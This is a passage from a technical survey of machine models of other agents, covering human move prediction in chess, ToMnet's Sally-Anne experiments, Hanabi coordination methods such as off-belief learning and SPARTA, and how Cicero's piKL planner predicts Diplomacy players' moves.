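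The models in the table choose moves without using the time left on the clock. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two nearly identical models, one with clock information and one without. Clock information raised accuracy by only 0.73 percentage points overall, but by 2.45 points when players had less than 5 per cent of their starting time left. Under that time pressure, people blundered on 11.6 per cent of moves, the model with the clock on 11.4 per cent and the model without it on 9.5 per cent. When the researchers kept the boards the same but changed the first model's clock input to show plenty of time, its blunder rate dropped to 9.0 per cent. The model thus reproduces an effect of time pressure without separately representing stress or what the player has failed to see.

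Search can improve these predictions if it starts from a model of human play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used Maia's moves and values for both sides in a tree search, so the simulated opponent was a copy of a human-like player. Accuracy rose from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent for players rated around 1900, but only from 51.1 to 51.3 per cent for those around 1100. The paper also introduces piKL, a related method for games with simultaneous moves, and Cicero's planner builds on piKL.

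A superhuman engine can also help predict the moves of elite players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) has Stockfish evaluate the 16 moves that Maia-3 rates most likely, then trains a small network to revise their probabilities. This raised prediction accuracy from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent in fast games by players rated above 3000. The gain was largest where Maia-3's first choice had a tactical flaw and the player avoided that move, which suggests that the engine's evaluations stand in for the player's own calculation. Gains were very small for players rated below 2800, but most of those positions had no engine evaluations, so the result is weak evidence about how much lower-rated players calculate.

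## Networks that learn to read other agents from behaviour

Maia-3 adjusts its predictions to a chess player's rating, but someone has to supply the rating. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes ToMnet, short for theory-of-mind network, which infers what kind of agent it is observing. Unlike Bayesian theory of mind, ToMnet has no built-in planner to run in reverse, so it has to learn how agents behave from examples.

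In each training example, ToMnet is given a few episodes of one unfamiliar agent's behaviour and then predicts what that agent does in a new episode. This is a form of meta-learning because the network gets better at forming predictions about new agents from little data. Its weights store what agents generally do, while the embeddings it computes from an agent's behaviour store what is particular to that agent.

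### The three parts of ToMnet

The agents act in an 11 by 11 grid with walls and four coloured objects. At each step, an agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. It "consumes" an object by stepping on it, which ends the episode. ToMnet receives the whole grid and every move as input, but not the agent's rewards, policy or identity.

The *character net* reads past episodes. It turns each one into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together. The resulting character embedding has two numbers in the simplest experiments and eight in the harder ones. The *mental-state net* reads the current episode up to the latest move and produces 32 numbers for each square, or 3,872 in all. The *prediction net* combines both embeddings with the current state of the grid:

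character = f(episode 1) + … + f(episode n)

mental state = g(current episode so far, character)

predictions = h(current grid, character, mental state)

The network outputs a probability for each of the five moves, a probability that the agent will consume each object, and a map of the squares the agent is likely to visit, weighted towards visits in the near future.

Training adjusts all three parts together to reduce a total error, or loss. The loss has one term for each kind of prediction, all weighted equally. The term for moves is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that ToMnet gave to the agent's actual move. It is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and 2.3 if it was one tenth. The loss does not reward a correct description of the agent's mind. "Character" and "mental state" are the researchers' names for summaries of past and present behaviour.

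### From random agents to trained ones

The first agents had no goals. Each moved at random, with its own fixed probabilities for the five moves. In one population, most agents strongly favoured a single move, while in another the probabilities were more even. For such agents, Bayes' rule gives the best possible prediction, which is a tally with a small starting count α for each move:

(times seen + α) / (moves seen + 5α)

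In the first population, α is 0.01, so after an agent takes one step to the left, the chance that its next step is also to the left is 1.01/1.05, or about 96 per cent. In the second, α is 3 and the chance is 4/16, or 25 per cent. ToMnet learned to approximate these probabilities without being given the formula. At this stage, its "theory of mind" amounted to counting an agent's past actions, as in fictitious play, but with a better prior.

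The next agents planned perfectly and usually wanted only one of the four objects. After observing one full episode, ToMnet could predict which object an agent would go for in a new grid. The researchers then gave 20 per cent of the agents a large penalty for each step, so these mostly went to the closest object. If an agent had taken a long route to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek orange again from anywhere in the grid. If it had taken a short route to a green one, ToMnet predicted that it would generally take something nearby. Like Bayesian theory of mind, ToMnet had learned to account for the trade-off an agent makes between getting the object it wants and walking less.

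The third set of agents were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning to reach a star and then a preferred object. Some were blind but had a memory, some could see a 5-by-5 window but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 agents and tested it on 120 others. They made each group from only 30 separately trained networks by swapping the object colours. The table gives the loss on the test agents, where lower is better.

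| Parts of ToMnet in use | Next move | Object consumed | Squares visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction net only | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| With character net | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| With mental-state net | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| With both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

The drop from 1.12 to 0.73 means that the typical probability ToMnet gave to the agent's actual move rose from about 33 to 48 per cent.

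The researchers also trained a version with a penalty on the amount of information in the embeddings. Only four of the eight character numbers then carried any information. Two separated the three kinds of agent and two encoded the preferred object. The embeddings also split the agents without memory into two groups the researchers had not known about, one that followed walls clockwise and one that followed them anticlockwise.

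### The Sally-Anne test

Psychologists use the Sally-Anne test to find out whether children understand that someone can believe something false. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. A child who understands that Sally did not see this will say that she thinks the marble is still in the basket. Rabinowitz and colleagues built a version for the grid, using agents with memory and a 5-by-5 view:

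1. The agent sees its preferred blue object but has to walk away from it to reach the star.
2. When it steps on the star, the four objects may suddenly swap places.
3. If the blue object's old location is within two squares, the agent can see that the object has gone. If the star is further away, it cannot.
4. ToMnet, which sees the swap in either case, predicts the agent's next move.

As expected, the agents were much less likely to turn back towards the blue object's old location after a swap they could see, and a swap out of sight made no difference. ToMnet predicted this pattern. After an unseen swap, it predicted that the agent would head for the old location, even though ToMnet's own view of the grid showed that the blue object was no longer there.

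This result could mean that ToMnet represents where the agent believes the object is and predicts the move from that. It could also mean that ToMnet has only learned how agents with limited sight behave, in particular that events more than two squares away do not affect their next move. The test compares predictions with and without a swap, so a network that gave no weight to distant squares could pass it.

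Other results rule out the simplest version of the second reading. ToMnet correctly predicted that agents would change course some steps after an unseen swap, so it was not ignoring distant squares altogether. It also did about as well when trained without swaps, so it had not memorized how agents react to them. But a more elaborate regularity would still be enough to explain its predictions: agents return to where they last saw the object, and search elsewhere if it has gone. To use that regularity, ToMnet would have to keep track of the old location, and a stored location that guides the predicted moves already functions partly as a belief.

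A learned regularity explains ToMnet's errors somewhat better than a record of what the agent had seen. ToMnet's predictions changed a little even for swaps that the agent could not see. Every agent in that experiment had the same field of view, so such a record should have produced a sharper difference between swaps the agent could see and swaps it could not.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained ToMnet to predict beliefs. They gave the agents an extra output that reported the probability that each object was on each of the 121 squares or absent. ToMnet learned to predict these reports, including false ones, using only the agents' behaviour as input. However, it needed the reports as training labels, which would be harder to get from people. The agents produced their reports and their moves as separate outputs from the same memory, so the reports had no effect on what the agents did.

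*Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) found that explicitly training an observer network on beliefs helped it predict other agents' goals, which suggests that training on behaviour alone does not give a network a full representation of beliefs. The benefit extended to agents whose decision-making differed from the observer's, but it was smaller for agents with less cognitive capacity.

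The two readings also make different predictions about unfamiliar situations, where a learned regularity is more likely to fail. The *AGENT* benchmark (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 3D animations based on experiments with infants. In one, a figure jumps over a wall to reach an object. The wall then disappears, and the model has to judge whether it would be surprising for the figure to jump again. An extended ToMnet did reasonably well on set-ups like those it was trained on but struggled with new physical layouts and new kinds of scenario. A model with built-in planning and physics generalized better. The benchmark covers goals and the effort needed to reach them but not false beliefs, so it is only indirect evidence about the Sally-Anne result.

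### Using the predictions to act

ToMnet observes other agents but has no goal in the grid and makes no moves of its own. Rabinowitz and colleagues leave its use inside an acting agent to future work. *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that ToMnet also sees everything. An agent that takes part in events usually sees only some of them, and its own actions change what the others know.

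In *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind*, Sclar, Neubig and Bisk (2022) study a game in which three or four agents move around a grid and exchange pieces of information. Agents earn more by telling others things the listeners do not yet know. Every agent can see the whole grid but can hear only agents on neighbouring squares, so it may see two others meet without knowing what they said.

Some agents had a table to track who knows what, with a row for each piece of information and a column for each agent. When the red agent tells the green agent something, red marks that piece as known to green and to any other agent within earshot. When green and blue meet too far away for red to hear, the "conservative" version of red's table doesn't change. In the "greedy" version, red assumes that each speaker chose the piece that the fewest agents nearby knew. A third version, which learned to estimate probabilities,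 brought no general improvement.

The best of these versions in each setting earned an average of 42 per cent more than an ordinary network with memory. With four agents, four pieces and a small grid, the network with memory earned 30, the best agent with a table earned 40, and an agent that received everyone's true knowledge earned 70. Some of the 42 per cent may come from the table's record of what the agent itself knows, rather than from modelling others. Knowing what the other agents knew was also not enough to play well, since a simple hand-written strategy beat the learned agent with the true knowledge by an average of 92 per cent when there were more pieces than agents.

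Sclar and colleagues also tested agents in situations that should require particular inferences. In one, the best move was to intercept an agent on its way to someone else. Agents with a table succeeded in 69 to 75 per cent of trials, but an agent with no memory did so in 74 per cent. In another, even the agent with the true knowledge never succeeded. Passing or failing such a test is therefore weak evidence about what an agent represents.

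These agents follow learned policies without looking ahead. *ToMCAT* (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025) connects a version of ToMnet to a system that plans, again in a cooking game. ToMnet summarizes the teammate in eight numbers for character and eight for mental state. A second network then refines random noise into a joint plan of what both cooks will observe over the next 64 steps. The agent follows this plan until events diverge from it, then generates another. It is a planner only in a loose sense, because it produces one plan at a time instead of comparing several.

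The table shows the average reward per episode when each soup is worth 20. In the first column of results, the system received four of the teammate's past episodes. In the second, it formed its character embedding from the first 100 steps of the current 200-step episode.

| Information that guides the plan | Four past episodes | No past episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No role or embeddings | 10.9 | 10.6 |
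| The agent's own role | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Its own role and the embeddings | 23.5 | 12.5 |

The embeddings helped a lot when the system had already watched the teammate, although pairs of agents that had trained together earned 42.0. Without past episodes, the gain over a plan not guided by embeddings was not statistically significant. Sequeira and colleagues attribute this partly to training, in which the system always had four past episodes. The teammates came from the seven profiles used in training, so the system mostly had to recognize a familiar type.

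Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, sort ten training partners into types by how well the partners play with one another, and train one policy for each type. During a game, networks predict the new partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion from the pile, and the agent uses these predictions to choose a policy. On average, this beat a single policy trained with all ten partners. But the method did nearly as well when the networks predicted the six basic actions instead of 44 intentions. Most of the benefit apparently came from telling the types apart, which hardly required knowing what the partner intended.

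### How much psychology the embeddings contain

ToMnet's embeddings can represent more about an agent's mind than a label such as "patient", but less than Bayesian theory of mind does. They can encode which object an agent prefers, how far it will walk to reach that object and how far it can see. They may also encode where the agent last saw an object, though the experiments are inconclusive on this.

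The prediction net combines this information, so the same preference leads to different moves in different grids. But it does not use a predicted belief to predict the move. Even in the version trained on belief reports, beliefs and moves are separate outputs from shared layers, so changing the belief output would not change the move output. In Bayesian theory of mind, by contrast, where the simulated student walks depends on what he believes.

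ToMnet produces its map of an agent's future positions in one pass, without simulating the agent's movements or thinking step by step. The system in *ToMCAT* generates a sequence of future steps that describe what the cooks will observe, but not what they will think.

The character embedding can persist between episodes, while the mental-state embedding is reset for each one. The character net adds up its summaries of past episodes, so their order does not affect the embedding. An agent that was friendly twice and then hostile once gets the same embedding as one that was hostile once and then friendly twice, so the embedding cannot represent a grudge that began after a particular quarrel.

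A similar pair of embeddings can describe something without a mind. Mahdavian and Diehl Martinez (2018), in *Theory of Machine Networks*, trained a simplified relative of ToMnet on cars in a racing simulator. One embedding summarized a car's recent responses to throttle, brakes and steering, and the other accumulated these summaries over time. After training on 42 cars, the network accurately predicted the movements of 12 new ones. Its embeddings placed sport utility vehicles close together, probably because they are heavy.

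## Modelling a partner's knowledge in Hanabi

ToMnet must infer what kind of agent it is observing. In the card game Hanabi, even players who know each other's habits perfectly have to work out what a particular move means, because each sees cards that the other cannot.

The 50 cards come in five colours, each with three 1s, two each of the 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The team tries to play every colour in order from 1 to 5 and scores a point per card, up to 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out all of a teammate's cards that match. Discarding a card recovers a token. If a player plays a card out of order, the team loses one of its three lives, and a team that loses all three scores zero.

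*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed the game as a benchmark with two tasks. In self-play, the partners can agree on a system in advance. In ad hoc play, an agent has only a few games to adapt to unknown partners.

### Reading a hint

Suppose a player thinks that one of their cards is playable with probability 1/3. The partner can see the card and would hint at it with probability 0.9 if it is playable and 0.2 if it is not. When the partner gives the hint, Bayes' rule raises the probability to

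(1/3 × 0.9) / (1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.69

If the partner does something else instead, the probability drops to about 0.06, so the absence of a hint is informative too.

The hint also has literal content. If it points out a green card, the player knows that the card is green, whatever the partner intended. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) call this grounded information in *Off-Belief Learning*. If the partners have agreed to name a card's colour only when the card is playable, the player can also infer that the green card is playable, but that inference depends on the convention.

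Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form of the calculation. For every hand the player might hold,

new probability ∝ old probability × probability that the partner, seeing this hand, would make this move

The program represents the partner only as a policy, which it queries once for each possible hand to form a belief about the cards. In the earlier bargaining example, the buyer knew how each type of seller behaved and inferred the seller's type, whereas the Hanabi player already knows how the partner behaves and infers the cards. The program must track what the partner can see, but it does not have to represent why the partner gives hints.

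### One belief for everyone

The calculation gets harder because the partner's move also depends on how the partner has interpreted the player's earlier moves. Each player would then need beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song et al., 2018) avoids this regress with a public belief, a probability distribution over all the hidden cards based only on information every player has. Each player can compute it separately and get the same answer.

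A player who acted on the public belief alone would make no use of the cards they can see in their partner's hand. The Bayesian Action Decoder therefore works as though the team had a coach who sees only the public information. Because the coach can't see the cards, it gives the next player a rule that covers every hand the partner might hold. A simple rule might be "If your partner's newest card is playable, hint red; otherwise discard your oldest card." The player looks at the partner's hand and follows the rule. Everyone knows the rule, so everyone can eliminate the hands for which it would have led to a different move. After a red hint, the probability that the newest card is playable rises from 1/3 to 1, because the probability of that hint is now 1 if the card is playable and 0 if it isn't, instead of the 0.9 and 0.2 in the earlier example.

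The coach is a neural network. Every player runs a copy of it, and the copies use the same random numbers so that they all choose the same rule. A two-player game has 6.2 × 10¹³ possible combinations of starting hands, too many to check one by one, so the program keeps a separate probability distribution for each card and estimates each update from a sample of 3,000 hands in training and 20,000 in the final tests.

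The Bayesian Action Decoder averaged 24.17 points and got a perfect score in 58.6 per cent of games, while FireFlower, the best hand-written program for two players, averaged 23.37. In these results, a team keeps its points after losing all its lives. Under the usual rule, which gives such a team zero, the Bayesian Action Decoder averaged 23.92 and FireFlower 22.56.

The program developed its own conventions in training. When one player hinted red or yellow, the other played their newest card on the next turn more than 80 per cent of the time. Foerster and colleagues estimate that roughly 40 per cent of the information players got about their cards came through conventions, and the rest from counting cards and the literal content of hints. They compare the Bayesian update to theory of mind because it depends on what the partner would have done in other circumstances. But the update doesn't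 require inferring what the partner wants, and it relies on every player running the same network.

### Implicit beliefs and shared codes

The Simplified Action Decoder drops the explicit belief. Each player is a network with a memory, and anything it infers about its cards stays implicit in that memory. In self-play training, the network learns partly by trying random moves, and a partner may mistake a random hint for a meaningful one, which makes conventions harder to learn. Hu and Foerster therefore show the partner, on each training turn, both the move the player made and the move it estimated to be best. After training, the player stops experimenting, so the two moves are the same.

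The best runs averaged 24.08 points with two players, 23.93 with three, 23.81 with four and 23.01 with five. Training took 72 hours on one machine with 40 processor cores and two graphics processors (GPUs). A plainer network, which had no access to the second move and treated its partner as part of the environment, averaged 21.29 with five players. With two players it averaged 23.97, slightly more than the Bayesian Action Decoder's 23.92, although Foerster and colleagues had trained the Decoder for the more lenient way of counting.

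Some hand-written programs do better still in larger teams, using a code in which the literal content of a hint hardly matters. In a five-player game, each player holds four cards and could be told to play or discard any one of them, which makes eight simple instructions. Suppose the team numbers these from 0 to 7. The player giving the hint works out the best instruction for each of the four teammates, adds up their numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by 8. The player signals this remainder by choosing which of the four teammates to hint and whether to name a colour or a rank, which gives eight combinations.

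If the numbers are 3, 6, 1 and 5, the sum is 15 and the remainder is 7. The teammate whose number is 6 can see the other three hands, whose numbers add up to 9, and only 6 would make the remainder 7. The other three work out their own numbers in the same way, so a single hint gives all four an instruction.

*Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) lists scores for WTFWThat, a program that uses such codes, with search added by other researchers. This version averaged 24.96 points with four players and 24.94 with five. WTFWThat's model of its teammates is little more than the assumption that they use the same code.

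### Search with a known partner

SPARTA, the search method added to WTFWThat, can improve any policy that the players have agreed on. Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, describe two forms. In the simpler one, a single player searches while the others follow the agreed policy:

1. The player lists every hand they could hold and eliminates those for which the policy would have given the partner different moves.
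2. For each legal move, the player draws hands from the list and simulates the rest of the game, with everyone following the agreed policy.
3. The player makes the move with the highest average score if it beats the policy's own choice by a set margin. Otherwise, the player follows the policy.

In the other form, all players run the same search on shared information whenever they have enough computing power. Lerer and colleagues prove that neither form can lower the team's expected score by more than a bounded approximation error. Search raised the best two-player score from 24.08 to 24.61.

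The method needs a lot of computation because of the list of possible hands. Learned Belief Search replaces the list with a network trained on self-play games to predict a player's hand one card at a time, based in part on the cards already predicted. The player samples hands from this network and discards any that contradict the visible cards. The simulations usually stop after 16 moves, and a value function then estimates the final score. Hu and colleagues compared the two kinds of search on a machine with five processor cores and one GPU, using larger hands to increase the amount of hidden information. The table shows average scores for two players, with the time per game in brackets.

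| Cards in each hand | Agreed policy alone | SPARTA, one player searching | Learned Belief Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.08 (under 1 s) | 24.52 (215 s) | 24.48 (47 s) |
| 6 | 24.57 (under 1 s) | 24.82 (1,747 s) | 24.76 (42 s) |
| 7, with only 4 hint tokens | 23.67 (under 1 s) | ran out of memory | 24.26 (58 s) |

Starting from a stronger policy, SPARTA scored 24.66 and Learned Belief Search scored 24.62. Learned Belief Search's network predicted hidden cards much better than predictions based only on hints and card counts, but less well than SPARTA's exact list, especially late in the game.

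The method works less well when several players search independently. With five-card hands, the score was 24.34 when both players searched and 24.48 when only one did.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, found a way for all players to search. Their program, Ataraxos, also samples hands from a trained network. It then uses simulations to shift the shared policy's move probabilities by a limited amount, instead of taking the best-scoring move. This presumably keeps the players close enough to the shared policy for their partners to interpret them correctly. In the five-player game, the average score rose from 23.49 with nobody searching to 24.01 with one player searching and 24.41 with all five searching.

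| Players, all searching | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.65 | 78% |
| 3 | 24.86 | 90% |
| 4 | 24.85 | 88% |
| 5 | 24.41 | 58% |

For each version of the game, training took three days on a single GPU, with two days for the policy and one for the network that predicts hands. During play, each search simulates 10,000 games. Sokota and colleagues describe all four scores as a new state of the art, but WTFWThat with SPARTA had already scored higher in the four- and five-player games.

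### Partners who trained separately

All these scores come from players who share a program. When Hu, Lerer and colleagues paired Simplified Action Decoder agents from different training runs, their average score fell from 23.97 to 2.52. Each agent had learned a good system of hints through the same training method, but the systems did not match. If a red hint means "play your newest card" to one player and "discard it" to the other, the team soon runs out of lives.

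*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) follows the philosopher David Lewis in defining a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem with several possible solutions. Driving on the left is the usual example, since either side works as long as everyone chooses the same one. Agents trained by self-play arrive at their conventions by chance, so a second training run may produce different ones.

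*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) introduces a training method that prevents some of these arbitrary conventions. The five colours of Hanabi are interchangeable, so the method shuffles their names between partners during training, and one player's red may be the other's blue. A convention that gives red a special meaning then fails too often for the agents to learn it, while a convention based on ranks can still work because the order of the ranks matters in the game. The designer has to specify which features are interchangeable, and the method cannot prevent arbitrary conventions that do not depend on those features.

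Off-belief learning is designed to stop agents from reading hidden conventions into a partner's moves. The agent interprets every past move as though a fixed policy had made it, and assumes that everyone will play well from now on. At level 1, this policy chooses moves at random. A random partner would give the hint in the earlier example equally often whether or not the card was playable, so the hint's two probabilities, 0.9 and 0.2, become equal, and the probability that the card is playable stays at 1/3. The player still learns the card's colour or rank, and the partner still has a reason to give hints whose literal content is useful.

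Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and gain 1 point.

- Pairs trained in self-play use the light. But in some pairs "on" means cat and in others it means dog, so agents from different pairs get +10 about half the time and −10 the rest.
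- Agents trained with off-belief learning remove the barrier and always earn 5, whoever their partner is.
- An agent that expects random moves in the future as well as the past ends the game for 1 point, since Bob might guess wrongly even after seeing the pet.

Off-belief learning also helps agents play with partners they haven't trained with. In ordinary self-play, what a hint means depends on how the partner responds, and how the partner responds depends on what the hint means, so many different conventions can be stable. Off-belief learning fixes the interpretation in advance, so each decision has only one answer when worked out backwards from the end of the game. For games in which players take turns, Hu and colleagues prove that every training run should reach the same policy, given the same fixed policy and the same amount of randomness in choosing moves.

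Designers can then add conventions in a controlled way. A level-2 agent interprets past moves as though a level-1 agent had made them. If its partner passes up an apparently good move, the agent infers that the partner can see something wrong with that move. A level-3 agent treats past moves as level-2 moves, and so on. The table shows average two-player scores for agents paired with partners from the same run, partners from separate runs, and a behavioural clone trained on human games from a website. The agents in the first row use a different type of network from the others, so comparisons with them are approximate.

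| Method | Same run | Separate runs | Human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The level-1 agent scores almost 21 points without any conventions. It knows for certain the colour and rank of more than 60 per cent of the cards it plays. It also does much better with the human clone than the Other-Play agent does, even though it infers less from its partner's moves.

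Most of the benefit of the higher levels comes from level 2. Extra levels can lower the score with some partners. The score fell from 15.99 at level 2 to 14.46 at level 4 with an Other-Play agent that relied on rank hints, but rose from 18.74 to 21.78 with an agent that preferred colour hints.

### Games with people

The human clone may be a weak player as well as an unfamiliar partner, which would partly explain the low scores with it. In three-player games, the best off-belief agent scored 14.09 with clones, and teams made up entirely of clones scored only 17.46.

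Tests with people are rarer because they are expensive. Foerster and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which no pairing of people with hand-written agents averaged more than 15 points. The Other-Play paper reports a small test in which non-experts who knew the game played once with an Other-Play agent and once with an ordinary self-play agent. It calls the results encouraging but warns that the method may not suit every task.

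*The Convention Gap* (2026) describes a 2019 study with 246 completed surveys. Of the people paired with an agent that considered what hints imply beyond their literal content, 41 per cent thought their teammate was human, compared with 24 per cent of those paired with a simpler agent. This does not by itself show that the first agent was a better partner.

Researchers have recently tried to make human-like partners easier to obtain. The 2025 AH2AC2 challenge, also described in *The Convention Gap*, provides stand-ins for human players built from games on hanab.live. Another 2025 project gives agents human-style conventions as additional actions they can choose. Earlier, Jacob and colleagues started with a policy that imitated human play and found that SPARTA, when kept close to that policy, scored much higher and predicted human moves at least as well.

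These stand-ins could still mislead researchers, because a clone that predicts most moves correctly might miss a convention that people use rarely but rely on heavily. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* therefore tests which individual conventions clones reproduce. Language-model players pose a different problem. Their training text may include guides to human conventions, so they could interpret a hint by recalling a guide, without working out why this particular partner gave it.

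### What a stranger adds to the model

Methods that achieve near-perfect play with a known partner model very little of the partner's psychology. They treat the partner as a policy that maps what the partner can see to a move. The policy may have a memory, and SPARTA simulates it to the end of the game, but none of these methods represents desires or moods separately from the policy. All players share the same score, so there is no motive to infer.

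Even some tactics that seem to require insight into other minds fit this pattern. In a "finesse", a player hints at a teammate's red 2 before anyone has played the red 1, and a third player infers that the red 1 is in their own hand. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) uses this move to show why players may need knowledge about each other's knowledge of strategies. But if the whole team shares a policy, the third player only has to work out which hands would have produced the hint under that policy.

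An agent playing with an unfamiliar partner is uncertain about the partner's policy. The successful methods so far assume less about the partner, or assume only that the partner plays sensibly, and do not learn about the individual. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people adapt to each other and even introduce conventions mid-game, which off-belief learning does not reproduce.

An agent could start to adapt by adding a belief about the partner's conventions. Suppose half of all players hint as in the first example, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and the other half give the same hint with probability 0.5 whether or not the card is playable. A hint from a stranger then raises the probability that the card is playable from 1/3 to 0.5, instead of 0.69. If the card turns out to be playable, the probability that this partner follows the informative convention rises from 0.5 to about 0.64.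 The partner's next such hint then raises the probability that the hinted card is playable from 1/3 to about 0.55.

This is a probability over types, like the one for the patient and impatient sellers. It persists from one hint to the next and describes the partner as well as the cards, but each type is only a pair of hint rates. The score is 24.10 points with a copy but 16.76 with a human clone, so a richer model could help, for instance one that represents what a person has forgotten or misunderstood. The Hanabi results do not yet show that it would help more than a better list of conventions.

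## What Cicero's models of Diplomacy players contain

Cicero, which the technology company Meta announced in 2022, was the first AI system to play the full board game Diplomacy at a human level, negotiating in English. Unlike Hanabi players, who share a score and so have no reason to mislead one another, Diplomacy players need help from rivals who are free to lie to them. Cicero's models of the other players are mostly predictions of where they will move their pieces, even though Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022) calls Diplomacy "a game about people rather than pieces".

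### The rules

Seven players control Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each, and anyone who gets 18 centres wins outright. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that Cicero played, which stops after eight game years if nobody has won. Each player then scores the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. A player with 12 centres, when the others hold 8, 6, 4 and 4, scores 144/276, or about 52 per cent.

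On each main turn, players talk privately in pairs, then all submit written orders at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, and a fleet can carry an army across water. When two units contest a region, the one with more support usually gets it, and if their support is equal, usually neither moves. Players rarely make progress alone, so they spend much of the negotiation asking others to support their units, though no agreement is binding.

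An action consists of one order for each of a player's units. A unit has 26 legal orders on average, so a player with five units has about 12 million possible actions, far too many for a planner to compare.

### A first prediction from the conversation

In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe a position in which Cicero, playing France, is at war with England. Both would gain from ending the war, and Cicero has just proposed a truce.

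- If England agrees to take its fleet out of the English Channel, Cicero predicts with 85 per cent probability that it will, and withdraws its own fleet.
- If England answers that it cannot trust France, Cicero predicts an attack with about 90 per cent probability and attacks Edinburgh.
- If England agrees on condition that France also leaves Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies on the coast.

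These predictions start from an anchor policy, a behavioural clone of human players. Its training data, from webDiplomacy.net, include 40,408 games with dialogue, which contain nearly 13 million messages. The clone takes as input the board, the recent orders and all of Cicero's own conversations, and predicts every player's orders. For each player, Cicero samples 30 actions from the clone and 30 from a policy that ignores dialogue and takes less compute, then keeps the 35 to which the clone assigns the highest probability.

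On its own, the clone is easy to manipulate. In one position, it gave a 94 per cent probability that England would ship an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, which England had not agreed to do, and the clone gave Belgium an 85 per cent probability. In human games, people usually send such thanks only after a real agreement, so the clone had learned to associate the two.

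### Planning with piKL

Cicero corrects the clone with piKL, the planning method of Jacob and colleagues. The method assumes that each player wants a high score but also tends to do what people usually do. For each player, it looks for the policy π that maximizes

U(π) = expected value of π − λ × D(π ‖ τ)

Here τ is the anchor policy, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π departs from τ. It is the sum of π(a) × ln(π(a)/τ(a)) over all actions a, and it is zero when the two policies are the same. The number λ (lambda) sets how strongly the anchor holds. If the value Q(a) of each action stays fixed, the best policy is

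π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose England has promised to withdraw. The clone gives a probability of 0.8 to withdrawing and 0.2 to attacking, but withdrawing is worth 0.3 to England and attacking is worth 0.5.

| λ | Weight for withdrawing | Weight for attacking | Predicted probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 × e³ ≈ 16.1 | 0.2 × e⁵ ≈ 29.7 | 0.35 and 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.8 × e^0.3 ≈ 1.08 | 0.2 × e^0.5 ≈ 0.33 | 0.77 and 0.23 |

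With λ at 0.1, piKL predicts a more than 50% chance that England will break the promise. This mixed policy gives U a value of 0.38, while copying the anchor and always attacking each give 0.34. With λ at 1, the prediction is almost the same as the anchor.

In a real game the values change, because the worth of an attack depends on what France does. Cicero therefore repeats the step 256 times for each opponent, updating the values as the simulated players change their policies. It simulates only the current turn, then uses a value function to estimate each player's final score from the resulting position.

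Cicero also varies λ, since some people stick to habits and promises more than others. In every round, it draws λ from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, then adjusts it for the uncertainty of the position. An advantage of one percentage point of the final score multiplies the odds of choosing one action over another by about 22,000 at the lowest λ and by only 1.03 at the highest. Brown and colleagues interpret each λ as a type of player.

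These types resemble the patient and impatient sellers, except that Cicero does not update their probabilities. It draws from the same six values whether a player has kept or broken every promise. The anchor policy may still reflect the difference, because its inputs include the conversation and the recent orders.

### Who has heard what

Cicero runs piKL separately with each of the other six players. If it planned for all seven at once, the simulated players would react to conversations they had never heard. For instance, when Cicero plays Italy and tells Austria that it will move to Venice, France should not be able to prepare for the move. In the run with Austria, the anchor policies for Austria and Cicero depend only on the board, the recent orders and their conversation with each other. The policy that ignores dialogue, which takes less compute, supplies the orders of the other five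 players.

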